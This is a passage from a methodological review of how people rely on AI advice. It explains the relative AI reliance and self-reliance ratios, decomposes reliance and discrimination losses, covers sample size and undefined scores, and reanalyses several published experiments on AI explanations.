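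Random switching also changes accuracy. If people had switched at random in 32.5% of disagreements, the rate without explanations, they would have been right 63.25% of the time. Switching at random in 55% of disagreements would have raised this to 65.5%. More frequent switching alone would therefore have produced most of the three-point gain from explanations.

The signal detection model also shows how often a person *should* switch. For a given sensitivity, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

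$$c^{*} = \frac{\ln\left(N_{\text{only person right}} / N_{\text{only AI right}}\right)}{d'}$$

For a sensitivity of 0.59 and the original cases, the best threshold is −0.87. A person with that threshold would take 88% of right advice and 72% of wrong advice. They would be right 71.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% from always following the AI.

The same reasoning helps interpret the main proposal in *Beyond AI advice*. The person and the AI answer separately, and when they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them. In simulations using the ten datasets, this was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice every time. *Beyond AI advice* attributes the advantage to people's poor discrimination in its abstract, and adds in its discussion that they take too little advice.

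The averages suggest that taking too little advice matters more. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Discrimination was therefore 0.18, only slightly above the 0.14 for people who saw the advice. But the AI disagreed with the first person in 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13, so siding with it more often increased accuracy. By these averages, the second person would be right in about 21 of the 34 disagreements, the same number as someone who always chose the AI's answer.

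### Separating the losses from reliance and from discrimination

Guo, Wu and colleagues offer a more general way to separate the two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything on the screen, including any explanation, but not the correct answer itself.

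Suppose that, of the 80 disagreements in the invented experiment, 40 are about long reviews and 40 are about short ones. The AI is right in 35 of the disagreements about long reviews and 15 of those about short ones. The calculation has four steps.

1. The *rational baseline* is the accuracy from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Always following the AI gives 70%.
2. The *rational benchmark* is the best accuracy from deciding case by case. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on long reviews and the person on short ones, and gets 35 + 25 = 60 of the disagreements right. With the 90 shared right answers, that makes 150 of 200, or 75%.
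3. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best accuracy the decision-maker could reach if they had to switch as often as real people did. Without explanations, people switched 26 times. The best use of 26 switches is to spend them all on long reviews, which gives an expected accuracy of 69.75%. With explanations, people switched 44 times. Spending 40 switches on the long reviews and 4 on short ones gives 74.5%.
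4. The gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark is the *reliance loss*, the cost of switching too often or too rarely. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and people's actual accuracy is the *discrimination loss*, the cost of switching in the wrong cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 75% | 75% |
| Best accuracy with the same number of switches | 69.75% | 74.5% |
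| Actual accuracy | 67% | 70% |
| Reliance loss | 5.25 points | 0.5 points |
| Discrimination loss | 2.75 points | 4.5 points |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 5 points here. This lets researchers compare experiments that differ in how much there is to gain from combining the person and the AI. The method also works when some mistakes are worse than others, because it can use any score instead of accuracy.

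Discrimination loss rose in this example even though sensitivity barely changed, because people who switch more often have more chances to switch in the wrong case. Someone who ignores the AI completely has no discrimination loss, since there is only one way to make zero switches. The loss measures how much people lose by choosing the wrong cases to switch in, at a given rate of switching. An experimenter who wants to know whether people's ability improved should also report sensitivity.

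Unlike the case-by-case definition, the framework says a person overrelies if they switch more often than the rational decision-maker, who switches in half of the disagreements here. By this definition, people underrelied without explanations, switching in 32.5% of disagreements, and slightly overrelied with them, switching in 55%. Following the AI on a long review is a sensible choice even when the AI turns out to be wrong, although it still lowers the person's RSR in that case.

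It is hard in practice to work out what a rational person could have known. Every hotel review is different, so the data can't show how often the AI is right about one particular text. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two limits. For the upper limit, they assume the decision-maker can recognise every case and knows its result, which would give 85% in the invented experiment. For the lower limit, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and find the better choice for each group. They check the result on data held back from the grouping, because very small groups would overstate how well the decision-maker could do.

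They applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' law school admission questions, on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People with AI advice did better than the baseline in every condition but fell far short of the benchmark. They switched somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all the loss relative to the benchmark came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source. This is a good reason to judge explanations by whether they help people pick out the AI's mistakes, not just by whether they make people more cautious.

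In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, by contrast, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because people's own answers added almost nothing to the AI's. No explanation could therefore have produced much complementary performance in that experiment.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's experiment on predicting rearrest, in which some people answered before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the best rate of following the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

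### What agreement allows accuracy to be

For tasks with two possible answers, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows what experimenters can still learn from the AI's accuracy, the agreement fraction and final accuracy if they didn't record participants' first answers.

Each agreement fraction limits how accurate people can be. With explanations, people in the invented experiment agreed with 82% of the advice, and only 70% of it was right. They must have agreed with wrong advice in at least 12% of decisions, so they couldn't have been more than 88% accurate. The minimum is 52%, as before. Without explanations, an agreement fraction of 0.73 allows anything from 43% to 97%. (Knowing the first answers as well narrows these ranges.)

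People who reject too much advice cannot be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 70% of the time, they have to agree with it in more than 40% of decisions to have any chance of doing better. If it is right 90% of the time, they have to agree in more than 80%.

People who agree with the same share $A$ of right and wrong advice have an expected accuracy of

$$A \times P_{\text{AI}} + (1-A)(1-P_{\text{AI}})$$

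where $P_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's accuracy. Whenever the AI is better than chance, this rises with $A$, so an explanation can improve accuracy just by making people agree more. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who start out agreeing at random with half of its advice, for an accuracy of 50%. One explanation reduces agreement to 30%, all of it with right advice. Another increases agreement to 90%, and every piece of advice that people still reject is right. Both raise accuracy to 60%, though people are making the best possible choices for their level of agreement in one case and the worst possible in the other.

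People can be above the random-agreement line without judging the advice at all. If people in the invented experiment had ignored the AI, they would have agreed with it 60% of the time and been right 60% of the time, while the line predicts 54% accuracy at that rate of agreement. The extra 6 points come from their own skill at the task. The random-switching benchmark avoids this problem because it starts from people's first answers.

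Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which is 0 at the bottom of the possible range of accuracy and 1 at the top. They argue that it allows comparisons between studies because the AI's accuracy doesn't influence it, but that accuracy is part of the formula and affects the score people get by agreeing at random. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people who agree at random score 0.70 when they agree with less than 30% of the advice and 0.30 when they agree with more than 70%. One study may therefore have a higher score than another only because its participants agree with the AI less often.

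Their reanalysis of one of their earlier experiments is more informative when agreement with right advice is separated from agreement with wrong advice. Without explanations, people agreed with 67% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. The rates were 66% and 55% when explanations highlighted only task-relevant features, and 63% and 48% when they highlighted gendered features. The highlighted features changed how often people agreed, but neither kind of explanation widened the gap between agreement with right advice and agreement with wrong advice.

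### Dermatologists who rarely switched

Applying the random-switching benchmark to published results can raise questions that the separate ratios don't. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating on a similar slider, without an explanation, and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and had it give wrong advice on 5 of the 24 lesions.

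The dermatologists adopted right advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 0.10, and kept their right answers in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 0.86. The sum is 0.96, slightly less than random switching would give. Yet Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists could to some extent tell right advice from wrong.

Part of the conflict may come from the scoring. An answer was right if it fell between 61 and 100 for a malignant lesion, or between 1 and 40 for a benign one. Anything from 41 to 60 was wrong for either kind of lesion, so the middle of the slider acted as a third answer. Suppose one dermatologist rates a malignant lesion at 65, sees the AI's wrong answer of 20 and moves to 55. Another rates a malignant lesion at 35, sees the AI's right answer of 80 and moves to 45. Both have moved 10 points toward advice that was 45 points away. The first has lost a right answer, which lowers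 RSR, but the second is still wrong and gets no credit in RAIR.

This scoring can push the sum below 1 even when people respond equally to right and wrong advice. It can also raise the sum, because a dermatologist who starts at 55 on a malignant lesion counts as wrong and needs to move only 6 points to count as adopting right advice. The published counts don't separate the middle answers, so readers can't tell which effect was larger. A recount with a single cut-off at 50 would remove the middle answer.

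The evidence that dermatologists could tell right advice from wrong comes from weight of advice, which was significantly higher for right advice (p < .001), though both averages round to 0.1. The comparison apparently included lesions on which the dermatologist already agreed with the AI. This matters because the same 3-point move toward advice of 80 gives a weight of 0.30 from a starting point of 70 but only 0.06 from 30. Dermatologists' first answers agreed with the AI in 67% of cases where it was right and at most 49% where it was wrong. Right advice could therefore have a higher average weight even if dermatologists couldn't tell it from wrong advice.

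Accuracy still rose by about 1 percentage point, because there were many more cases where only the AI was right than where only the dermatologist was. If the published counts are correct, dermatologists gained 139 right answers from good advice and lost 82 to bad advice, a net gain of 57. If they had changed the same number of answers at random, they would have gained about 157 and lost about 64, a net gain of about 92.

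The study also found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, while those with more medical experience had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR. We would expect both results if trust and experience affect the threshold for switching. Experienced doctors followed fewer of the AI's mistakes, but neither result shows that they are better at spotting them.

### Panels of AI advisers

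*More Isn't Always Better* tested several AI advisers and found large changes in how often participants switched, with little sign of better judgement. Participants in Japan made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Each adviser was a simple model that was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

With a single adviser, RAIR and RSR summed to 1.08 for income, 1.09 for reoffending and 0.98 for dating, so people were little better than chance at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. The next table shows results for panels of three. When a panel is divided, following the advice means following the majority.

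| Task | Panel of three | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | unanimous | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Income | divided | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending | unanimous | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Reoffending | divided | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Dating | unanimous | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Dating | divided | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

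When the panel was unanimous, people switched far more often in all three tasks. RAIR rose by 22 to 44 percentage points, and RSR fell by 33 to 39. Discrimination was close to zero throughout and did not change in a consistent direction. These figures are rough because they come from averaging each participant's ratios, and some participants had very few cases in which only they were right.

The researchers also didn't assign unanimity at random. It arose when all three models happened to agree about a case, so unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. For example, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel may have misread the profile and so been quick to change their minds. To isolate the effect of consensus, an experimenter would have to show the same case with a unanimous panel to some participants and with a divided panel to others.

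Switching more often when advisers agree can still be good judgement, because unanimous advice is usually more accurate. Suppose the panel is right and the participant wrong in 40 of 50 disagreements when the panel is unanimous, but in only 20 of 40 when it is divided. The participant switches at random, 80% of the time when the panel is unanimous and 30% of the time when it is divided, so they show no discrimination within either group. Across both groups, however, they take 38 of 60 pieces of right advice and 14 of 30 pieces of wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of 0.17, because they used agreement among the advisers as a clue to which advice was right. Calculating discrimination only within each group would miss this skill, so an experimenter should also calculate it across the groups.

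## Analysing small and uneven counts

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is usually the least precise of the measures, because it uses only the decisions where the person's initial answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. In the invented experiment, 30 of the 200 decisions in each condition count toward RSR, compared with 50 for relative AI reliance (RAIR), 80 for the switch fraction and all 200 for the agreement fraction.

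We assume for now that these decisions are independent. The RSR of 0.80 without explanations has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.90. The change from 0.80 to 0.60 is not significant (p = .09), and its interval runs from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.03. The rise in RAIR from 0.40 to 0.64 is significant (p = .02).

Explanations changed the odds of switching to right advice from 20:30 to 32:18, and the odds of switching to wrong advice from 6:24 to 12:18. Both changes multiply the odds by 2.67. Only the first is significant, mainly because RAIR has more cases, so it would be a mistake to report that explanations helped people accept right advice without making them follow more wrong advice.

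### How many decisions a study needs

The usual formula for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose average is $\bar p$, gives the number of cases needed in each condition:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For a fall in RSR from 0.80 to 0.60, the formula gives 82 cases per condition. Only 15% of decisions in the invented experiment qualify, so the experimenter would need roughly 550 decisions per condition. The invented experiment, with its 30 cases, had only about a 39% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take 294 cases, or nearly 2,000 decisions, per condition.

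These numbers are too low if each person answers many questions, because some people cling to their answers and others give them up easily. If each person supplies $m$ qualifying cases, the required number of cases grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3 and each person makes 20 decisions, three of which qualify. The factor is 1.6, so the experimenter needs about 131 cases from 44 people per condition, instead of 82 cases from 28 people. The number is slightly higher still if some people supply more cases than others.

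Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more people. If each person made 67 decisions, ten of which qualified, the factor would be 3.7 and the study would still need 31 people per condition. Adding AI mistakes also produces more qualifying cases, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Averaging people or pooling cases

Suppose one participant keeps their right answer in their only qualifying case, and another does so in two of eight. Their RSRs are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Pooling their cases gives 3 of 9, or 0.33.

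Both figures are correct. The average gives every person the same weight, so one decision by the first participant counts as much as eight by the second, while the pooled figure gives every decision the same weight. A hospital that wants to know how many correct diagnoses its doctors will abandon needs the pooled figure. A psychologist who wants to know how a typical person behaves needs the average, and should ask each person enough questions to make their ratio meaningful.

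Pooling all participants' cases and averaging each participant's ratio can give systematically different results. People who are good at the task supply more cases for RSR because their initial answers are right more often. If they are also better at resisting wrong advice, pooling gives a higher RSR than averaging. Papers should therefore state which method they used. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, for example, averages each participant's ratios.

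A pooled ratio needs a confidence interval that allows for repeated answers from the same person. One way to get it is the bootstrap, in which the analyst randomly draws as many participants as the original sample had, with replacement, and includes all of each person's decisions. The analyst recalculates RSR for the new sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

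Campagner and colleagues use a refined version of the bootstrap, but they count two values as significantly different only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. This rule is too strict. In the invented data, the intervals for RAIR run from about 0.26 to 0.54 without explanations and from 0.51 to 0.77 with them, so they overlap even though the difference is significant. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is better.

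### Participants who have no ratio

A participant whose initial answer was never right when the AI was wrong has an RSR of 0/0, which is undefined. Some software converts this to 0, the same score as someone who gave up every right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Using that 0 would wrongly treat the participant as completely overreliant, since they had no such answers to give up.

Coding people with no qualifying case as 0 also makes less able people look more overreliant. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on two questions, and everyone has a 70% chance of keeping each right answer. In a group whose first answers are right 60% of the time, 16% of people will have no qualifying case. In a group whose first answers are right 30% of the time, 49% will have none. Coding them as 0 gives average RSRs of 0.59 and 0.36, although both groups are equally likely to keep a right answer.

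*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* enters 50% instead, which would give averages of 0.67 and 0.60 in this example. The distortion is smaller, but the entered values are still invented, and they pull every condition's average toward 0.5, which makes real effects look weaker.

When a participant has no qualifying cases, it is better to leave the score blank and report how many participants in each condition have no score. The average then describes only people with at least one qualifying case. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides RAIR by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio, however, is undefined for anyone who never follows wrong advice, so leaving those scores blank would remove some of the best participants.

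### A study with two wrong answers per batch

*Knowing About Knowing* shows how much these choices can matter. It examines the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate how well they are doing, and tests whether people who overestimate their own performance take too little advice from an AI.

The study recruited 314 people through Prolific and kept the 249 who passed every attention check. Each participant answered 16 logic questions with four options each. One question asked which fact would most strengthen a physician's argument that people in the physician's country suffer fewer ulcers. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. They earned £2.50 plus 10 pence for each right decision.

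Participants answered a batch of six questions, a middle set of four and another batch of six. In each batch of six, the AI gave right advice on four questions and wrong advice on two. During the middle set, half the participants received a tutorial that showed whether their final answer was right and, if it wasn't, why the correct answer was better. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Half of each group saw explanations, which highlighted the five pieces of text that a logical-reasoning model had given the most weight. This made four groups of 62 or 63 people.

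After each batch of six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. The next table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets, for people who underestimated, accurately estimated and overestimated their score on the first batch.

| Measure | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 (0.16) | 0.61 (0.15) | 0.45 (0.19) |
| Agreement fraction | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.69 (0.21) | 0.59 (0.24) |
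| Switch fraction | 0.50 (0.28) | 0.53 (0.31) | 0.32 (0.32) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 0.65 (0.21) | 0.53 (0.27) | 0.28 (0.22) |
| RAIR | 0.65 (0.36) | 0.58 (0.37) | 0.27 (0.33) |
| RSR | 0.67 (0.44) | 0.41 (0.47) | 0.27 (0.43) |

People who overestimated themselves had the lowest average on every measure, but their relative self-reliance (RSR) did not differ significantly from that of people who estimated accurately. The researchers conclude that overestimators rely too little on the AI.

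The standard deviations of RSR are large for a score between 0 and 1. With two pieces of wrong advice, each person can have at most two qualifying cases, so their RSR must be 0, 0.5 or 1. If every score were 0 or 1 and the average were $M$, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{M(1-M)}$. For the three averages in the table, this formula gives 0.47, 0.49 and 0.44, only slightly more than the actual values. Nearly everyone must therefore have scored 0 or 1. RAIR varies less because each person could have up to four qualifying cases.

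Many participants probably had no qualifying case. First answers were right about 41% of the time, so if the two questions with wrong advice were no harder than the rest, about a third of participants would have answered both wrong at first.

The paper's formulas don't say what score these people received, but its results suggest that it was 0. For the 50 overestimators who took the tutorial, the paper reports a correlation of −0.359 between the change in self-assessment and the change in RSR, with a p-value of .005. The p-value fits that correlation only if essentially all 50 people had an RSR in both batches, which is hardly possible with two chances per batch. (The corresponding figures for underestimators don't match each other for the full group, perhaps because of a misprint.)

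The averages also look too low unless undefined scores were counted as zeros. An RSR of 0.27 would mean that overestimators gave up 73% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, although they switched to its answer in only 32% of all disagreements. If 40% of them had no such case and scored 0, the rest would have averaged 0.45. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2025) published the data and code as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"*, so researchers can recalculate RSR with the undefined scores left blank.

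Explanations had no significant benefit. In the first batch, people with and without them did not differ significantly in accuracy or any reliance measure. In the second batch, the p-values for the effect of explanations were .148 for accuracy, .153 for RAIR and .632 for RSR. Explanations also did not significantly improve people's estimates of their own performance or make the tutorial more effective. Only 28% of those who saw the highlighting rated it helpful or very helpful.

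But the study could not have detected a moderate effect on RSR. The researchers had calculated that they needed 244 people, but their calculation did not account for how few cases each person's RSR would be based on. With scores this variable and a significance threshold of .0125, average RSR had to differ by about 0.20 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a third of participants scored 0 by default, the average RSR of the others would have had to change by about 0.30 to produce that difference.

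### Different people, different cases

RSR has the same selection problem as RAIR when researchers compare people of different skill, and more data doesn't solve it. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on five easy questions and five hard ones. An expert and a novice both keep a right answer 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. The expert gets all ten right at first and has an expected RSR of 0.70. The novice gets only the easy ones right at first and has an expected RSR of 0.90. The novice seems better at resisting wrong advice, although the two would be equally likely to keep a right answer on any given question.

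Guessing can have the opposite effect. Someone who guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and will have little reason to keep the answer when the AI disagrees. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task and the participants.

Random assignment largely solves this problem when researchers test explanations. Both conditions contain similar people, and each first answer comes before the explanation for that question, so the qualifying cases should be similar too. The main exception is when earlier explanations change people's later first answers, as happened with apartment prices. The problem remains when researchers compare novices with experts, or confident people with hesitant ones, because these groups aren't randomly assigned.

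Another problem with *Knowing About Knowing* is that it used the same six answers to sort people into groups and to measure their reliance. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four right. One follows a piece of wrong advice, scores three and is classed as an overestimator. The other rejects it, scores four and is classed as accurate. Overestimators would therefore tend to have a lower RSR even if overestimation had no effect on reliance.

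The same problem affects the tutorial results. Among people who took the tutorial, underestimators' RSR fell from 0.72 in the first batch to 0.30 in the second, while overestimators' RSR rose from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. But people were classed as underestimators partly because they had scored high, and some of those high scores were luck. We would expect underestimators to do worse on the next batch, and overestimators to do better, even without a tutorial.

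To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare the changes with those of underestimators and overestimators who had no tutorial. When they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, no measure on the second batch differed significantly at their threshold. A better design would use one set of questions to classify people and another to measure their reliance.

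### Modelling each decision

A mixed-effects model analyses individual decisions instead of one ratio per person. For a task with two possible answers, the analyst takes every initial disagreement and models the odds of switching to the AI's answer:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{switch})}{1-P(\text{switch})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 (E \times R) + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{question}}$$

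Here $E$ is 1 with explanations and 0 without, and $R$ is 1 when the advice is right and 0 when it is wrong. The term $u$ accounts for differences between people in how readily they switch, and $v$ accounts for differences between questions.

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of explanations on switching to wrong advice, so a positive value means a lower RSR. For right advice, the effect is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$. Testing $\beta_3$ therefore shows whether explanations affect the two kinds of switching differently. A significant result for RAIR and a non-significant one for RSR cannot show this. In the invented data, if we ignore differences between people and questions, $\beta_1$ is ln 2.67, or 0.98, and $\beta_3$ is 0.

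The model is a better choice than averaging when people have different numbers of qualifying cases or answer different questions. Someone with no qualifying case for RSR adds no decisions with wrong advice to the model, so they don't need an invented score. Accounting for each question's difficulty reduces the selection problem but can't remove it, because people who knew the answer and people who guessed it correctly may still respond differently to the same advice. If the explanation may help on some questions and hurt on others, the model should let its effect vary by question.

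With few participants or questions, the model may not produce stable estimates, so a pooled ratio with a bootstrap interval is safer. When most participants have only one case each, it is hard to estimate how much they differ. Even when the model works well, researchers should report the raw counts and convert its results back into RAIR and RSR, which are easier to understand than odds.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of them. The paper analysed the 3,840 decisions using a model with terms for participants and cars. The cars differed greatly in difficulty. For a car one standard deviation easier than average, the odds of a right answer were about 2.5 times as high, enough to raise accuracy from 64% to roughly 82%.

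The model estimated almost no variation between people, but they may still have differed in how much they relied on the AI. The model predicted whether the final answer was right, and following more advice makes that more likely when the AI is right and less likely when it is wrong, so differences in readiness to follow advice partly cancel out. Detecting them requires a model that predicts whether people followed the advice.

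The AI gave right advice in three times as many decisions as it gave wrong advice, so the effect of explanations was estimated more precisely for right advice (standard error 0.087) than for wrong advice (0.141). People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.69 to 1.20, is compatible with a rejection rate with explanations anywhere from about 32% to about 44%.

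Mishra and colleagues did not record participants' first answers, so these figures are rejection rates, not relative self-reliance (RSR). An RSR from the same experiment would have been even less precise, because fewer decisions would have qualified.

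## Testing whether explanations increase overreliance

The argument that explanations increase overreliance has three steps:

1. An explanation makes a piece of advice more persuasive.
2. It makes wrong advice more persuasive as well as right advice, because an AI system can give plausible reasons for its mistakes.
3. People who see explanations therefore take more right advice, which raises relative AI reliance (RAIR), and more wrong advice, which lowers relative self-reliance (RSR).

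The invented experiment fits this argument well, because explanations raised RAIR and lowered RSR but hardly changed people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Real experiments have produced more mixed results.

### Results that would count against the argument

If explanations don't raise RAIR, they probably don't make advice more persuasive. If they raise RAIR without lowering RSR, they persuade people selectively, which means people have become better at judging advice. If RSR falls without any rise in RAIR, people have become more overreliant because their judgement has got worse, rather than because the explanations persuaded them.

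A non-significant change in RSR doesn't refute the argument, because RSR is calculated from so few decisions. A better test is to work out how far RSR would fall if the only change were that people became more willing to switch, and then check whether the data rule out a fall that large. When people can't tell right advice from wrong, RSR falls by one point for every point that RAIR rises.

Several experiments in this section recorded no first answers. For these, the nearest substitutes for RAIR and RSR are the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject. The values aren't comparable with those of RAIR and RSR, but if the experimenters assigned people to groups at random, a difference between the groups still shows the effect of the explanation.

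### Two warnings from 2021

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from Bansal and colleagues. They asked crowd workers to classify 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions, about as often as people working alone. Each condition had around 100 people. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words. For the law questions, the researchers wrote short arguments for each option, partly based on an exam preparation book.

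Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when they also saw the words that supported its answer (p = .24). But on beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

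Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to spot, and that participants, who got feedback after every answer, learned to rely on the AI less.

This exception matters because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the law questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. With so few mistakes, those in one task could easily be more obvious than those in another, and recruiting more participants would not solve that. Because the comparison group could also see the AI's confidence, this tests what explanations add to an answer with a confidence score, rather than to an answer alone.

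*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, published in full in 2021, reports four experiments. In the first, as in the weight-of-advice experiment described earlier, everyone saw the same predicted apartment prices, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. The last two of the twelve apartments were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model got their prices badly wrong. People who could see the calculation corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

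The researchers suspect this result arose because people who had a lot of detail on the screen were less likely to notice that an apartment was odd. Persuasion doesn't explain the result well, because people who saw a simple, transparent model did not follow it significantly more closely on the ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped.

Their later experiments are consistent with this explanation. The effect appeared again when they lowered the prices to typical American levels. It did not appear in the third experiment, which measured weight of advice and so had people price every apartment before they saw the model. In the fourth, transparency again made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, unless a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

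The third experiment raises a concern about RSR, which requires people to answer each case before they see the AI's advice. While answering, they may notice a problem that the explanation would otherwise have distracted them from. Sequential trials may therefore understate how much explanations increase overreliance in software that shows its advice immediately.

### Highlighted words

Schemmer and colleagues tested the argument with both ratios. They recruited 200 people through Prolific and analysed data from 199, of whom 100 saw only the AI's advice and 99 also saw highlighted words. Each participant judged 16 hotel reviews, first alone and then with advice. The AI was a classifier that was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers selected eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong. They used LIME to choose the highlighted words and coloured each one to show which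 answer it supported and how strongly. Participants earned 12 cents for each right decision, did not know how accurate the AI was, and got feedback only on two practice reviews.

| Measure | Advice only | With highlighted words | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% | .05 |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% | .54 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | not reported |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.50% | 53.85% | not significant |
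| Accuracy of final answers | 53.94% | 56.30% | not significant |
| Change in accuracy | −1.56 points | +2.45 points | .02 |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighted words reduced underreliance without affecting overreliance. They argue that people can't simply have relied on the AI more often, because that would have lowered relative self-reliance significantly.

#### Did people just switch more?

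The two ratios only weakly support this conclusion. Without explanations, people kept their first answer 72% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong, and 70% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right. The high RSR therefore mostly shows that people rarely switched, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

If the highlighted words only made people more willing to switch, RSR would have had to fall by roughly 9 points, to about 63%, for RAIR to reach 38.87%. The observed drop was 2.4 points, but the published test result implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the data don't quite rule out a drop of the predicted size.

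It is also uncertain whether discrimination improved. The sum of the two ratios rose by 6.9 points, but if participants' RAIR and RSR were uncorrelated, the p-value would be about .27. People who switch readily tend to have a high RAIR and a low RSR, which makes the estimate more precise, but the correlation would have to be about −0.7 for the rise to be significant. Even the increase in RAIR is borderline, since a t-value of 1.95 with 199 people gives a p-value just above .05.

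The change in accuracy is better evidence that people did more than just switch to the AI's answer more often. The AI was right on only half of these reviews, slightly less often than people's first answers, so taking its advice at random would have made people slightly less accurate. But accuracy rose 2.45 points among people who saw highlighted words, while it fell 1.56 points among the others.

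But the reported ratios don't account for a gain of that size. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, a RAIR of 38.87% and an RSR of 69.45% would raise accuracy by only about 0.7 points. The rest may reflect how the researchers averaged the ratios, or answers that people changed even though the AI agreed with them. Highlighted words probably helped people judge the advice a little in this experiment, but the result needs to be repeated before we can be confident. A pretest by the same team had shown signs of a lower RSR.

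#### The conflicting confidence figures

The paper also reports how much people's confidence, rated from 1 to 7, rose after they saw the advice. The table gives an average rise of 0.19 without explanations and 0.06 with them, but the text describes a larger rise with explanations.

The text is probably right, and the table most likely has the two averages swapped. A separate model of how explanations, confidence and reliance are related also found that confidence rose more with explanations. The t-value for confidence (−2.33) has the same sign as the t-value for RAIR, and RAIR was higher with explanations. This is weaker evidence because the paper's signs are inconsistent. The t-value for the change in accuracy is positive (2.29), although accuracy also improved more with explanations.

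If so, highlighted words made people more confident without making them trust the AI more. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

#### A near-repeat and a task with birds

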